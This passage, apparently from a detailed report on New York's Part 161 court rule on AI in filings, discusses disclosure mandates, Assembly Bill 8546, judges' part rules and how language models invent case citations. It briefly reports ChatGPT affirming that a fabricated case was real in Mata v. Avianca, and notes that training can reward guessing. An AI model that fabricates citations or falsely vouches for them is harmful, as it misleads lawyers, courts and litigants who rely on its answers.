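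- **Deterrence of useful work.** Lawyers who fear sanctions may avoid tools that would save their clients money or help people without lawyers.
- **Intrusion.** Describing how a lawyer used AI could reveal legal strategy, which the law protects as attorney work product.

The first two are drafting faults that a court can fix. Paykin notes that Canada's Federal Court requires a declaration only when AI was used to "create or generate" content, and exempts tools that only suggest changes to a person's writing. But the tools that a rule should cover change over time. In 2023 the article could treat the AI search features of legal databases as posing no risk of fake citations. Those services now write answers as well as find documents, and *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes an October 2026 case in which a filer admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.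 A judge drafting a disclosure rule today would have reason to include a product that a rule might reasonably have left out three years ago.

The concern about work product depends on how much detail a court demands. One early order required filers to identify both the program and the specific passages it had helped to draft, which might reveal where a lawyer had needed help. A statement that AI was used reveals much less. In *Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition*, a standing order required every filing to state whether generative AI had been used and, if so, that someone had checked the result. The plaintiff argued that the order compelled speech and encroached on work product, among other objections. In April 2026, Nina Wang, a federal judge in Colorado, found the arguments "without merit".

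The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (2026), which reported the decision, observed that courts already compel many statements in briefs, including word counts and certificates of service. The decision concerned a fairly light requirement, and Wang did not analyze work product separately in the quoted passages. Still, the decision suggests that opponents of disclosure would do better to argue that it is unwise than that it is unlawful.

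The committee went further than the article by also opposing mandatory disclosure for people without lawyers. Grossman, Grimm and Brown saw "no problem" with making them disclose help from generative AI. They compared it to existing rules in some places that require a person without a lawyer, or a lawyer who quietly helped that person write a filing, to tell the court about the help. The committee's policy covers "attorneys and parties" alike. Neither the memorandum nor the main report explains the difference. The reason may be that the dilemma, if it is valid, applies to anyone who signs a paper.

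The authors also accepted warnings in judges' standing orders and, if a court felt it had to act, a court-wide rule adopted after public comment. New York followed this advice fairly closely, with a statewide policy, a comment period and a model rule that contains a warning.

### Do disclosure rules reduce errors?

The evidence that disclosure rules prevent invented citations is poor. Courts have had such rules since 2023, and invented citations have kept appearing. Martinson (2025), in *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist*, reported that federal judges were still adopting new requirements while lawyers continued to get into trouble. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025, since updated), a study of public defenders, reports that judges nationwide had issued more than 100 orders on AI by April 2026, ranging from bans to disclosure mandates. One tracker had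 recorded 1,345 incidents of fabricated citations by then. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that a public tracker listed 2,203 court matters by October, 1,264 of them from 2026.

National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) draws the conclusion in its title from this sort of record, arguing that the mixture of disclosure orders, bans, warnings and uneven penalties has done little to stop fake citations. The persistence of fake citations shows that the rules have not solved the problem. It does not show that they have no effect, for several reasons:

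- Most judges did not have such a rule. Paykin cites a Law360 count from February 2024, in which about 16 percent of federal district and magistrate judges had issued some kind of order on AI.
- Use of AI was growing quickly, so the number of errors could rise even if disclosure made each filer somewhat more careful.
- Courts and opponents became more alert to fake citations, and disclosure itself might help them find more.

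A fair test of disclosure requirements would compare how often filings contain invented citations in the courtrooms of judges who require disclosure and of similar judges who do not, ideally both before and after the requirement began. None of these sources makes that comparison. The lack of such evidence also weakens the case for the committee's preferred method. Grossman, Grimm and Brown wrote in 2023 that existing rules provided "adequate deterrence", but the growth in cases since then counts against that claim at least as much as it counts against disclosure. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), which identified more than 1,000 filings with hallucinated citations, concludes that the problem is "not yet self-correcting".

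Judges' experience with disclosure orders is mixed. Gabriel Fuentes, a federal magistrate judge in Illinois, was among the first to require disclosure and withdrew the order about a year later. Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence* reports that Fuentes found it no longer necessary and slightly burdensome. Paykin writes that most judges with such orders have since narrowed or dropped them, but gives no source. Martinson found that two federal judges added certification requirements in 2025. In Manhattan, Judge Broderick still requires any party that uses generative AI to disclose it. Yeary (2026) cites a December 2025 decision there that warned a party against submitting fake citations and noted that the rule also applies to people without lawyers.

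### Questions after filing

The policy against mandatory disclosure applies only "upon submitting papers". The co-chairs explained that a judge who comes across a possible hallucination may still ask the filer whether AI produced it. The answer can help the judge understand how the error happened, decide whether to distrust the other citations, and assess how candid the filer is being.

This exception is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI use is irrelevant whether or not the filer checked the paper. If AI use can matter to a judge who later questions a brief, it could also have mattered to the opponent who first received it. The co-chairs can fairly argue that asking about a few suspicious papers is much less work than requiring a statement with every paper, and that the judge will by then have a specific reason to ask.

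They described this questioning as part of an inquiry into a possible hallucination, but the policy's wording does not limit it to such cases. A judge could read the policy to permit asking every lawyer about AI at the first hearing after a filing. Doing so routinely would in effect require disclosure, which would go against the policy's purpose, if not its text.

### Why the committee treats evidence differently

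The draft does not count evidence as a paper, and the co-chairs wrote that courts might properly require disclosure of AI use in evidence, or even prohibit some uses. The evidence subcommittee, on which Grossman also sits, went further, saying that lawyers already have an "affirmative obligation" under New York's discovery laws to tell the court and the other side that they intend to introduce AI-generated or AI-enhanced evidence.

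The subcommittee illustrated the danger with a trial in which a witness reveals during cross-examination that AI enhanced a photograph the jury has already seen. The other side demands a mistrial. Earlier disclosure would have let both sides examine the original and argue about the enhancement before the jury saw the photograph.

Timing matters especially in New York because its courts apply the *Frye* test, under which novel scientific evidence is admissible only if the relevant scientific community generally accepts the method. A dispute about an AI tool may require a separate hearing with experts. The subcommittee therefore wanted parties in civil cases to disclose AI-generated evidence when they disclose their experts, and to raise *Frye* issues at least 30 to 60 days before trial. In criminal cases, where prosecutors already have statutory deadlines, it recommended that the defense disclose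 expert evidence raising *Frye* issues 30 to 60 days before trial. A lawyer who fails to disclose could face sanctions, a mistrial or exclusion of the evidence.

There is a good reason to treat court filings and evidence differently. Anyone with access to a law library can look up a case cited in a brief, however the lawyer found it. But a recording's value depends on its history, and nobody can look up whether a conversation took place. With evidence, the court often mainly needs to know how someone made it.

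A person who fabricates a recording is unlikely to disclose it, and critics see the same weakness in disclosure for briefs. The subcommittee recognized this problem and asked what the remedy should be if a party intentionally hides the use of AI, but it still recommended disclosure for evidence. Self-reporting can evidently be worth having even when the worst offenders will not comply, so this objection to disclosure for briefs is less decisive.

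The subcommittee's legal basis is also weaker than its summary implies. In its detailed report, the subcommittee acknowledges that no statute specifically addresses an expert's use of AI, and it recommends disclosing such use before testimony although "there is no official rule". Lawyers may have a duty to disclose it under general discovery law, but courts have not yet determined the extent of that duty.

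The draft lists affidavits among the papers for which filers should not have to disclose AI use, but it excludes anything offered as evidence, as affidavits often are. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a federal case in Minnesota, the state attorney general's office filed an expert's declaration without knowing that it contained fake citations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attorneys May Have to Ask Expert Witnesses "Whether They Have Used AI"* (2025) quotes the court's suggestion that lawyers may need to ask their experts whether they used AI and how they verified its output.

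The evidence subcommittee cites *Kohls* in recommending that courts require this. If a New York lawyer filed a similar expert affidavit with a motion, the policy's exclusion of evidence would probably apply, so the policy would not prevent courts from requiring disclosure. A lawyer's own affirmation describing the history of the case probably counts as a paper. The draft doesn't clearly say how to treat a client's affidavit that AI helped to write, although the client's choice of words may matter a great deal if the facts are in dispute.

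### Assembly Bill 8546

Some New York legislators favor mandatory disclosure, which the committee rejected. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the civil practice law and rules* (2025), or Assembly Bill 8546, would require it in civil cases. Assembly member Lavine introduced the bill on May 20, 2025, five months before the co-chairs sent their memorandum.

Anyone who served a paper drafted with the help of generative AI would have to attach a separate affidavit disclosing the use of AI and certifying that a human had reviewed the source material and verified that the generated content was accurate. An appellant's brief drafted with such help would need a similar disclosure and certification. The law would take effect 90 days after enactment.

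The bill has two counterparts in the Senate. Brad Hoylman-Sigal's S2698 went to the Senate Judiciary Committee on January 22, 2025, according to LegiScan's *NY S02698* (2025), and followed a similar bill he introduced in May 2024. LegiList's *S 9794* (2026) records that Luis Sepúlveda introduced another version, S9794, on April 6, 2026. A related proposal, described in BillTrack50's *NY A09097* (2025), would extend disclosure beyond courts to clients and criminal defendants.

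The best argument for the bill is that it would require every filer who used AI in any civil court to verify the result, whatever the judge's own practice. The filer could not just assume that a plausible citation was genuine, but would have to swear in an affidavit that someone had reviewed the source material. A sworn statement also carries more weight than an implied one, and a knowingly false one could be perjury. Opposing parties and judges would get whatever help disclosure can give them without having to wait for a suspicious citation.

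The bill's worst feature is its definition of generative AI, which includes the use of "machine learning technology, software, automation, and algorithms to perform tasks", as well as robots and any technique designed to approximate a cognitive task. Paykin, who chairs the state bar association's technology committee but wrote in a personal capacity, argues that this covers nearly all AI, including spelling checkers, translation programs and a phone's calendar. He is right about the definition, but some of his examples would not trigger the affidavit, because the bill applies only to papers "drafted with the assistance of" such technology. A calendar does not help to draft a brief, though a grammar checker arguably does. Many lawyers would probably attach the affidavit to everything as a precaution, and readers would then learn nothing from it.

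Paykin also criticizes the lack of an enforcement mechanism. The bill sets no penalty and names no enforcer, and it has no exemption for trivial uses or grace period for correcting mistakes. He adds that a lawyer who left out the affidavit would not risk perjury. This gap is serious because careless filers are the most likely to omit the affidavit. The gap is smaller for filers who attach a false affidavit, because a court could treat a false material statement in it as frivolous conduct under Part 130.

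Paykin argues more broadly that the bill is unnecessary because courts have punished AI-related misconduct under existing rules in every reported case. Those cases show that judges can impose penalties once they find an invented citation, but they cannot show that existing rules prevent such citations, which is what the bill's supporters want a new rule to do. Paykin also wrongly attributes the court system's statement that lawyers should not have to disclose AI use to the October 2025 policy for judges and staff. That policy does not regulate lawyers' filings, and the statement comes from Part 161.

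If the bill became law, it would override Part 161 in civil cases, because the legislature has the final say over court procedure. Lawyers would have to file the affidavit even though the court system's policy is not to require disclosure. Part 161 would continue to govern criminal cases, which the bill does not cover.

That looked unlikely to happen in 2026. In June, more than a year after the bill was introduced, the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8546* (2025) page still listed it in the Assembly Judiciary Committee, and neither house had passed it. No further progress had been reported by early December. The two-year legislative session ends with the year, so unless both houses pass the bill before then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January 2027.

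## Part 161, from the proposal to the rule in force

Unless the legislature passes a bill like A8546, Part 161 governs the use of AI in New York court papers. Its four short sections define AI, set out the policy against bans and disclosure requirements, and let judges make rules for their own courtrooms. They impose no new duty on the people who file papers. The appendix contains the model rule, which requires them to review their papers for invented material but applies only where a judge adopts it.

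The New York State Unified Court System blurred this distinction in its June 2 notice to lawyers, which presented the review duty as part of the new rule. Lee writes in *New York Judges Get Fresh Guidance on AI-Generated Errors in Court Papers* that the rule "gives courts teeth" to deal with hallucinations, but the rule's four sections contain no penalty. In a courtroom without a part rule on AI, a lawyer who cites an invented case in a filing faces the same consequences as before June 1.

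### Courts and cases

The draft policy applied to "all courts of the Unified Court System", and the adopted version adds "in both civil and criminal cases". The draft wording already covered the criminal courts, so the addition mainly prevents anyone from arguing that Part 161 has the same limits as Part 130, which covers only civil cases. The policy also applies in small claims and in the Family Court cases that Part 130 leaves out.

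### What counts as AI

The most important change from the draft is that the adopted rule applies to AI in general. The draft covered only generative AI, and its definition required training on large datasets. The adopted rule does not define generative AI.

The definition of AI itself also changed. The draft used the opening sentence of the definition in federal law and added "or generate content" at the end. The adopted version drops those words and follows the longer federal text, part of which the New York City Bar Association quotes in a working group report. A system now counts as AI if it can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people set, and if it uses its inputs to do three things:

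- perceive "real and virtual environments"
- turn those perceptions into models through automated analysis
- use the models to "formulate options for information or action"

These conditions make the definition of AI narrower than the draft's, but the rule covers more than the draft did because it is no longer limited to generative AI.

The definition seems to cover chatbots, though without the words "generate content" it describes robots more clearly than software that writes. The Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence and the Courts explained in its report that generative AI writes by repeatedly predicting the next word, so a chatbot does make predictions. The model rule's warning about hallucinations would also make little sense if the definition left chatbots out.

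Search tools are a less obvious case. Suppose a legal research service uses a model trained on earlier searches to estimate which decisions are most relevant to a lawyer's question, and lists those first. The service writes nothing, so it would probably not have counted as generative AI. But it probably counts as AI under the adopted rule, because the ranking is a recommendation based on a model and the list gives the lawyer options for information. A search that only finds every decision containing an exact phrase probably does not count, because it doesn't build or use such a model.

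The table applies the same reasoning to other tools. Its entries are interpretations, since neither version names any product or type of software.

| Tool | Draft ("generative AI") | Adopted rule ("AI") |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that drafts an argument | Covered | Covered |
| Written answer from an AI feature of a research service | Covered | Covered |
| Search that ranks cases with a trained model | Probably not covered | Probably covered |
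| Grammar program that uses a trained model to suggest new wording | Arguable | Probably covered |
| Dictation software that uses a trained model | Arguable | Probably covered |
| Spelling checker that compares words with a fixed list | Not covered on its own | Probably not covered on its own |
| Search for an exact phrase | Not covered | Probably not covered |

The words "on its own" matter for the spelling checker because the adopted definition, like the draft's, applies to a whole system rather than to the feature a lawyer uses.

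The wider definition can help or burden filers, depending on which part of the rule applies. It helps them under the policy, because judges should not ban any of these tools or require filers to disclose using them. It therefore does less harm here than in Assembly Bill 8546, where a wide definition would mean more affidavits.

The wider definition makes the model rule more burdensome. Suppose a lawyer finds cases through a ranked search, writes the brief without a chatbot, and unknowingly copies a fictitious quotation from a colleague's old brief. The draft model rule would probably not have applied, because the lawyer had not used generative AI. Under the adopted version, using the ranked search probably means that the lawyer's signature certifies that the brief contains nothing fictitious, even though the search did not cause the error.

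Neither version explains what it means to "use" AI in preparing a paper. Paykin quotes Carolyn Elefant, who asked in 2024 whether, under a proposed rule for a federal appeals court, a lawyer uses generative AI by considering its suggested language and then rejecting it. Elefant also asked about a lawyer who accepts the suggestion but later rewrites nearly all of it. Filers do not need to answer these questions under the policy, because it does not require them to disclose AI use, but the questions matter under the model rule, which applies only to people who use AI.

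### What counts as a paper

The rule keeps the draft's definition of a paper. A paper must be meant "for submission to a court", so a lawyer's notes for questioning a witness do not count, even if AI wrote all of them. Esquire Solutions' *New York’s Part 161 Will Reshape AI Use in Depositions* makes a similar point about summaries and outlines for depositions, which are sessions of sworn questioning before trial. But the article overstates the rule when it adds that the duty to verify applies in full once the material reaches the court in a pleading. Under Part 161, that duty applies in full only where a judge has adopted the model rule, though signing a paper always carries the older duties.

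The model rule also mentions papers "served on another party". This probably has a limited effect, because such a document must still meet the definition of a paper, which would cover a brief that a lawyer has sent to the other side but not yet filed, but not normally a letter proposing a settlement.

### What the policy discourages

Section 161.3 contains the policy against bans and mandatory disclosure in two sentences, both of which use "should not". The section is identical to the draft except that "AI" replaces "generative AI".

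Under the sentence on bans, AI use should be allowed "as long as such use is in accordance with the duties" that apply to everyone who submits papers. A judge could therefore argue that the policy does not protect a litigant who has repeatedly filed invented cases, and forbid that litigant to use AI for the rest of the case. The sentence on disclosure has no such condition. Read literally, the policy would let the judge bar that litigant from using AI but discourage the milder step of requiring disclosure. This is probably a drafting accident, since the committee's co-chairs were concerned in their memorandum to the Administrative Board with rules for everyone who files, not orders against someone who has already misused AI.

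The policy leaves judges other ways to guard against invented citations. They can require every filer to state expressly that each cited decision exists, as long as filers do not have to reveal whether they used AI. They can require citations to the official reports, or copies of unusual authorities. They can still ask about AI after finding a suspicious citation.

### What the model rule requires

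The model rule begins by stating that anyone who uses an AI tool is expected to understand its "capabilities and limitations". It then warns about hallucinations, summarizes the older duties and adds the review and certification requirements. The possible penalty is for failing to meet "this requirement", which most naturally means the review requirement. So a lawyer who barely understands a chatbot but checks every citation would probably not be in breach.

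All of this applies only to AI-assisted papers. If two lawyers cited the same fictitious case without checking it, one from a chatbot and the other from an old brief, only the first would make the model rule's extra certification. This fits poorly with the committee's principle that a lawyer's responsibility for a paper does not depend on how it was prepared. The broad definition of AI reduces the inconsistency in practice, since few lawyers now write a brief without any covered tool, but a rule covering every signed paper would have removed it.

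The paper also doesn't show whether the certification applies, because the filer makes it by signing. A judge must find out whether the filer used AI before penalizing them under the model rule.

### Public comment and the unexplained changes

The Women's Bar Association of the State of New York raised several of these problems on December 29, 2025, the last day for comments. In its letter (New York State Unified Court System, 2025), the association welcomed the statement that lawyers may use AI but said its members had questions and concerns.

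The association wanted narrower definitions. It suggested limiting "artificial intelligence" to systems that infer from data how to generate outputs and have some autonomy or ability to adapt. It also suggested expressly excluding "long-standing, low-risk office technologies". It warned that defining generative AI by its training on large datasets might soon be out of date, since future systems could rely on smaller, specialized datasets. It preferred a definition based on the ability to generate new content that the user has not determined in advance.

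The final rule only partly matches these suggestions. It no longer mentions large datasets, because it no longer defines generative AI, and it now mentions inference. But it does not exclude office software, and it now covers AI in general, whereas the association wanted to target the risks of generative AI.

The association also asked whether the model rule created a heightened duty of care for AI users alone, and pointed out that the proposal did not explain how a court would tell whether someone had used AI. The adopted text resolves neither question. Judges can ask the filer whether they used AI, but Part 161 provides no procedure for checking the answer.

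As an alternative, the association suggested adding "including use of generative artificial intelligence" to the certification in Part 130. This would have kept the reasonable-inquiry limit, which the model rule lacks. But it would not have helped in criminal cases, and the wording was unclear because a signer might seem to be certifying that the use of AI was not frivolous, when the concern is whether the paper's contents are frivolous.

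The New York State Unified Court System's order adopting Part 161 gives no reasons for the changes, and neither does the rule's entry on the list kept by the New York State Office of Court Administration (2026). The reference to criminal cases and the switch from "existing rules" to "existing authority" make sense as responses to the limits of Part 130. The change from generative AI to AI in general is harder to explain. It may reflect the committee's argument that AI is now built into ordinary software, or a wish to avoid disputes about which tools are generative. Either reason supports a broad policy against bans and disclosure requirements better than it supports extending the model rule's strict certification to people who used only a search engine or grammar checker.

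### Can a judge still require disclosure?

Section 161.4 allows a court, "in its discretion", to adopt a part rule on the use of AI in court papers. A court that decides to have one "is encouraged" to adopt the model rule. A judge can therefore have no rule on AI, adopt the model rule or write a different one. The text is unclear on whether a judge's own rule may require the disclosure that, under section 161.3, filers should not have to make.

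On the restrictive reading, judges can choose the wording of their rules, but only within the limits of the policy. The co-chairs told the Administrative Board that the policy was meant to place "some outer limits on the regulation of generative AI use". They also wanted to prevent conflicting part rules, which the policy can hardly do if every judge is free to ignore it. The state constitution also requires the rules of individual courts to be consistent with general rules, which arguably include Part 161.

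On the permissive reading, the policy is advice, because "should not" is weaker than "shall not" or "must not" and the drafters used mandatory language elsewhere. Section 161.1 provides that the policy "shall apply" to all courts, and the model rule states what filers are "required" to do. The discretion in section 161.4 has no express limit, such as a requirement that part rules be consistent with the policy. A judge who demands disclosure might therefore be rejecting a recommendation without breaking a rule.

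The report of the Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence and the Courts supports both readings. The committee wanted outer limits "to discourage the enactment of rules that would be unduly restrictive", but it also recognized judges' "inherent authority" over the people who appear before them and sought an approach that would respect judicial independence. Limits that only discourage such rules do not really limit judges, and the committee seems to have wanted the uniformity of a binding rule without telling judges that they had to follow it.

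If section 161.4 lets a judge require disclosure despite the policy, as the permissive reading holds, it also lets the judge ban AI altogether, because the policy uses the same words, "should not", for both. That would defeat the main purpose of Part 161. The text contains no basis for allowing disclosure requirements but not bans.

A lawyer challenging a judge's disclosure requirement might also cite section 202.1(c) of the New York State Unified Court System's *Uniform Civil Rules For The Supreme Court & The County Court*, which refers to local court rules "not inconsistent with law or with these rules". "These rules" are those in Part 202, which does not include Part 161, so the lawyer would have to argue that Part 161 counts as "law" and that one judge's part rule counts as a local court rule. The court would still have to decide whether a requirement can be inconsistent with a policy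 that uses only "should".

Commentators have not resolved the question either. Esquire Solutions writes that judges remain free to adopt their own rules on AI, but does not consider whether those rules may require disclosure. Both the New York State Bar Association's *AI and the Courts* and Lee describe Part 161 as a uniform statewide "floor". This could mean a minimum level of freedom for filers, which judges may not reduce by requiring disclosure, or a minimum level of regulation, which judges may add to.

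In its June 2 notice, the closest thing to an official answer, the New York State Unified Court System told lawyers that the new rule "does not mandate disclosure". This is true on both readings, because a rule can leave out a statewide disclosure requirement without preventing a particular judge from imposing one.

The restrictive reading better fits the purpose of Part 161, but the wording favors the permissive one. The Administrative Board knew that some judges required disclosure, because the committee's report cited several of their rules, and it could have invalidated such requirements in a single sentence. A judge who insists on disclosure is going against the court system's stated policy, but a lawyer would be unwise to assume that the requirement is void. It is safer to comply and, if the issue is worth contesting, to object at the same time.

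### Justice Maslow's rule

The rules of Aaron Maslow, a trial judge in Kings County (Brooklyn), show why the question matters in practice. The version in the New York Supreme Court's *Hon. Aaron D. Maslow* (2026) is dated April 20, 2026, nearly four weeks after Part 161 was adopted. It was still on the court's website in mid-June, after Part 161 took effect.

Section C15 requires a certification with all motion papers. The filer must state either that no generative AI was used to draft any affidavit, affirmation or memorandum of law, or that an attorney or unrepresented party reviewed all the generated text for accuracy and approved it. Anyone who used generative AI must also identify the program, the documents containing its output and the parts it drafted. One certification can cover several documents.

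This is the kind of disclosure that the policy discourages. The rule was still in place in June, which suggests that Maslow saw no conflict with Part 161 or did not think Part 161 was binding, though he may simply not have revised the page. Section B2 of his rules gives them priority over certain statewide rules on motions if the two are inconsistent. It does not mention Part 161, so it is not evidence that he claims the power to override it.

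Even on the restrictive reading, some of section C15 would survive. It covers affidavits, and Part 161 does not apply to affidavits offered as evidence. Section C15 also requires an attorney who finds hallucinations in an opponent's papers to tell the court immediately, which was not in the version Maslow quoted in October 2025. Nothing in Part 161 discourages this requirement or his requirement that lawyers cite New York decisions by their official citations where these exist. Both can help expose an invented case without revealing who used AI.

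Maslow enforced the earlier version in *Augustin v. Formula 3 Brooklyn Inc* (FindLaw), a wage dispute involving a car wash. Two defendants without lawyers, a father and son, had filed a memorandum with at least five AI inaccuracies or hallucinations. One citation, supposedly to a decision about the exchange of evidence before trial, actually belonged to a criminal appeal over burglary and robbery convictions. Maslow held a sanctions hearing but only warned them.

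The defendants then asked to amend their answer to the complaint. This time they included a certification that they had used generative AI "solely for drafting assistance" and had reviewed the document. Maslow found the certification inadequate because it did not name the program and covered only the proposed answer, not the other motion papers. He denied the motion on October 23, 2025.

The motion had problems besides the faulty certification. The son appeared to have prepared his father's affidavit, which a nonlawyer may not do for someone else, and the proposed answer did not show what had changed. The motion might well have failed even with a proper certification. But the decision shows that litigants can disclose their AI use and state that they checked the result, as these defendants did, and still not satisfy a detailed part rule.

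*Augustin* is also a good example of why a judge might want such a rule. Maslow had already spent time tracing the defendants' false citations and had reason to look closely at their next filing. That history would have justified an order directed at the defendants, but it is a weaker reason to require a certification from every lawyer who files a motion in his courtroom.

### Other judges' rules

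Maslow was one of several judges who required disclosure. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025) summarized five state judges' disclosure requirements in November 2025, shortly before the court system released the draft of Part 161 for comment or at about the same time. The law firm chose these rules as examples, so its list does not show how common such rules were.

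| Judge | Who must make a statement | What it must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Aaron D. Maslow, Kings County | Everyone who files motion papers | Whether they used generative AI; if so, the program, the parts it drafted and confirmation of review |
| Nancy M. Bannon | Everyone who files papers for a motion, hearing or trial | Much the same as Maslow's rule |
| Michael J. Norris, Niagara County | Filers who used generative AI | The tool, the parts it drafted and confirmation of human review |
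| Peter A. Weinmann | Filers who used generative AI | The program, the parts it produced and confirmation of accuracy |
| Grace M. Hanlon, Chautauqua County | Filers who used generative AI for drafting | Disclosure of that use and confirmation that all citations have been verified |

Under Hanlon's, Norris's and Weinmann's rules, if a brief had no statement, the lawyer might not have used AI or might have ignored the rule. Maslow and Bannon removed that uncertainty by requiring a statement from everyone. A careless filer then had to either make an expressly false statement or leave the statement out, which the judge's staff could easily notice. The drawback was that even lawyers who never used AI had to complete the certification. Bannon's rule also covered letters, where her part rules allowed them.

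According to Greenberg Traurig, Hanlon defined generative AI as technology that can create new content in response to a prompt by learning from a "large reference database of examples". The committee, which cited Hanlon's rules in its report, used very similar wording in its draft definition. The final rule therefore dropped a definition that at least one New York judge was already using. Judges' rules that apply only to generative AI now cover a narrower category of technology than Part 161 does.

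The Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence and the Courts also cited General Rule 18 of Jeffrey Pearlman, who hears matrimonial cases in Manhattan; a section of the rules of David Zuckerman in Westchester County; and paragraph 17 of the Suffolk County Surrogate's Court protocols. It said these rules impose "certain requirements" on people who submit AI-assisted papers, but did not describe each one. They may not all require disclosure, because the committee's survey also found rules that only warn filers about AI or remind them to check its output. Rules that only warn or remind would be compatible with Part 161 on either reading.

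It is unclear what became of these rules after June 1, apart from Maslow's, or whether any judge has adopted the model rule. Part 161 sets no deadline for judges to revise their existing rules and does not require them to report what they do. A lawyer therefore still has to check the particular judge's rules before filing, the inconvenience that a statewide policy was supposed to reduce.

### The Commercial Division's proposal

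In June 2025, the Commercial Division's advisory council proposed Rule 6(e), which was closer to Part 161 than the committee's opposition to it might suggest. According to Fox Rothschild's *AI in New York Litigation*, the proposal imposed "one core expectation": lawyers had to independently review AI-assisted papers for accuracy, integrity and compliance with their existing duties.

The council also shared the committee's dislike of disclosure requirements. *A Tool to Locate but Not Analyze* reports that the council argued that businesses and their lawyers might already be using generative AI extensively and would react badly to "unnecessary disclosure or certification requirements". The council presented the rule partly as a way to show the business community that the division valued innovation and low costs. This argument aimed to attract commercial cases to New York as well as prevent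 errors, so it would have been less persuasive for a rule covering Family Court or criminal trials.

The disagreement was therefore mainly about whether one division should have its own rule. The committee prevailed, at least in practice, since Rule 6(e) stalled and Part 161 applies in the Commercial Division as it does in every other state court. The division's policy is still much like the one its council wanted, except that each judge decides whether to impose the duty to review AI-assisted papers, which the council wanted to apply throughout the division.

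The council has since turned to citations themselves. On April 15, 2026, three weeks after the adoption of Part 161, the court system invited comments on another change to Rule 6. In August, *Sharper Briefs, Smarter Discovery* (Carino, 2026) still described the change as a proposal, one that would require pinpoint citations in Commercial Division filings. A pinpoint citation identifies the page or passage that supports a statement, not just the decision.

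Such a rule would apply whether or not a lawyer used AI, so it would avoid the dispute over disclosure. It could also help catch citations to real decisions that do not support the argument, which a check for nonexistent cases misses. A chatbot can invent a page number as easily as a case name, but a judge or opponent who looks up the citation would know which page to check.

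## How AI errors enter filings and how lawyers are told to check

Requiring page numbers makes a bad citation easier to find, but it doesn't stop AI from producing one. A language model, the type of program behind ChatGPT, can invent a case even when it is working as its developers intended. Knowing how this happens helps lawyers predict likely mistakes and choose checks that will find them.

### How a language model invents a case

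Developers train a language model on an enormous amount of text. The model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a passage, usually a word or part of a word, and the training software adjusts the model to make the correct piece more probable. Training leaves the model with patterns from the text, not stored copies it can look up. The model can usually cite a famous decision correctly because the decision appears in thousands of documents, but it may retain almost nothing about a routine appeals court ruling.

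Suppose a lawyer wants a New York appeals court decision holding that a landlord who accepted late rent for years cannot suddenly evict the tenant for paying late. The lawyer asks a chatbot that has no search tool. If the model has no strong pattern for a real case on the point, it may build a false one in these steps:

1. The question makes the vocabulary of landlord and tenant disputes more probable, so the model starts with typical party names, such as a realty company and a person's surname.
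2. After the names, a New York citation usually continues with a volume number, "A.D.3d" (the third series of the Appellate Division's official reports) and a page number. The model fills in numbers that fit this format.
3. It adds a court and a year that suit the volume number.
4. It describes the holding. The most probable description is the one the lawyer asked for, because the preceding text presents the case as an answer to the question.

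The model doesn't look anything up at any of these steps. It adds each piece to fit what it has already written, so once it has invented a name, it is more likely to invent the rest. Because the lawyer's question shapes the invented case, the case often suits the lawyer's argument unusually well. A surprisingly convenient holding is therefore a reason to check the citation first.

A volume of reports contains hundreds of decisions, so an invented volume and page number can easily match a real but unrelated case, like the burglary appeal that Justice Maslow found in *Augustin*. Asking the chatbot whether a case is real doesn't solve the problem if the chatbot can't look it up. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether one of its invented cases was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was.

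Training can also encourage guessing. If a test awards one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with a 10 percent chance of being right will average 0.1 points by guessing and zero by declining to answer. Lawyers have the opposite incentive, since a false citation does far more damage to a brief than a missing one.

### What a legal database changes

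Legal research services reduce the problem by giving the model real documents to work from, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence and the Courts reviewed a legal aid tool of this kind, HHIRT, which helps lawyers find relevant decisions. A typical system works like this:

1. The software turns the lawyer's question into a search of a database of real decisions.
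2. The search selects passages that seem relevant.
3. The software gives the model those passages along with the question.
4. The model writes an answer from the passages, with links to the decisions.

The model can now copy a citation from a passage instead of reconstructing it from patterns. The software can also confirm automatically that each cited decision is in the database. Both features make wholly invented cases much less likely.

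Other errors can remain because the model still writes the answer by prediction and the search may have chosen the wrong passages. In the rent example, the search might return a decision about a commercial lease when the tenant lives in an apartment, or a paragraph in which the court summarizes the tenant's argument before rejecting it. If the model presents that argument as the holding, the lawyer gets a false statement of the law with a working link to a real case.

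A model may also misquote a court by putting quotation marks around a paraphrase, or by joining two sentences that the court wrote several pages apart. The result sounds like the court and may even be a fair summary, but the court did not write the passage as quoted.

| Error | Does retrieval help? | Check that would find it |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Yes, a great deal | Look up the citation and compare the names, court and date |
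| The case is real but does not support the point | Partly | Read the relevant passage and enough of the decision to understand it |
| The quotation is invented or altered | Partly | Search the decision for the exact words |
| The words come from a dissent or a party's argument | Partly | Find out who is speaking in the passage |
| A later decision overruled the case | Only if the system checks later history | Use a citator, a tool that lists later decisions citing the case |
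| A fact about the client's own case is wrong | Not if the system searches only legal sources | Compare it with the testimony, exhibits and other records |

Automated screening works best against citations to nonexistent cases, because a computer can easily test whether a citation matches a document. It helps less when a filing misrepresents a real case, because catching that error requires someone to understand both the decision and the argument. As lawyers move from general chatbots to research services, more of their mistakes will probably involve real cases.

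### What researchers measured in 2024

In 2024, Stanford researchers tested how often such errors occurred by putting just over 200 legal questions to products including two leading legal research tools, Lexis+ AI and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research. Varun Magesh, Faiz Surani, Matthew Dahl and colleagues published the results as *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). They counted an answer as accurate only if it was correct and properly grounded in its sources, and as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported something.

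The Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence and the Courts quoted the percentages of accurate and hallucinated answers. The last column shows the remainder, which would include correct answers without proper support.

| Product in 2024 | Accurate | Hallucinated | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
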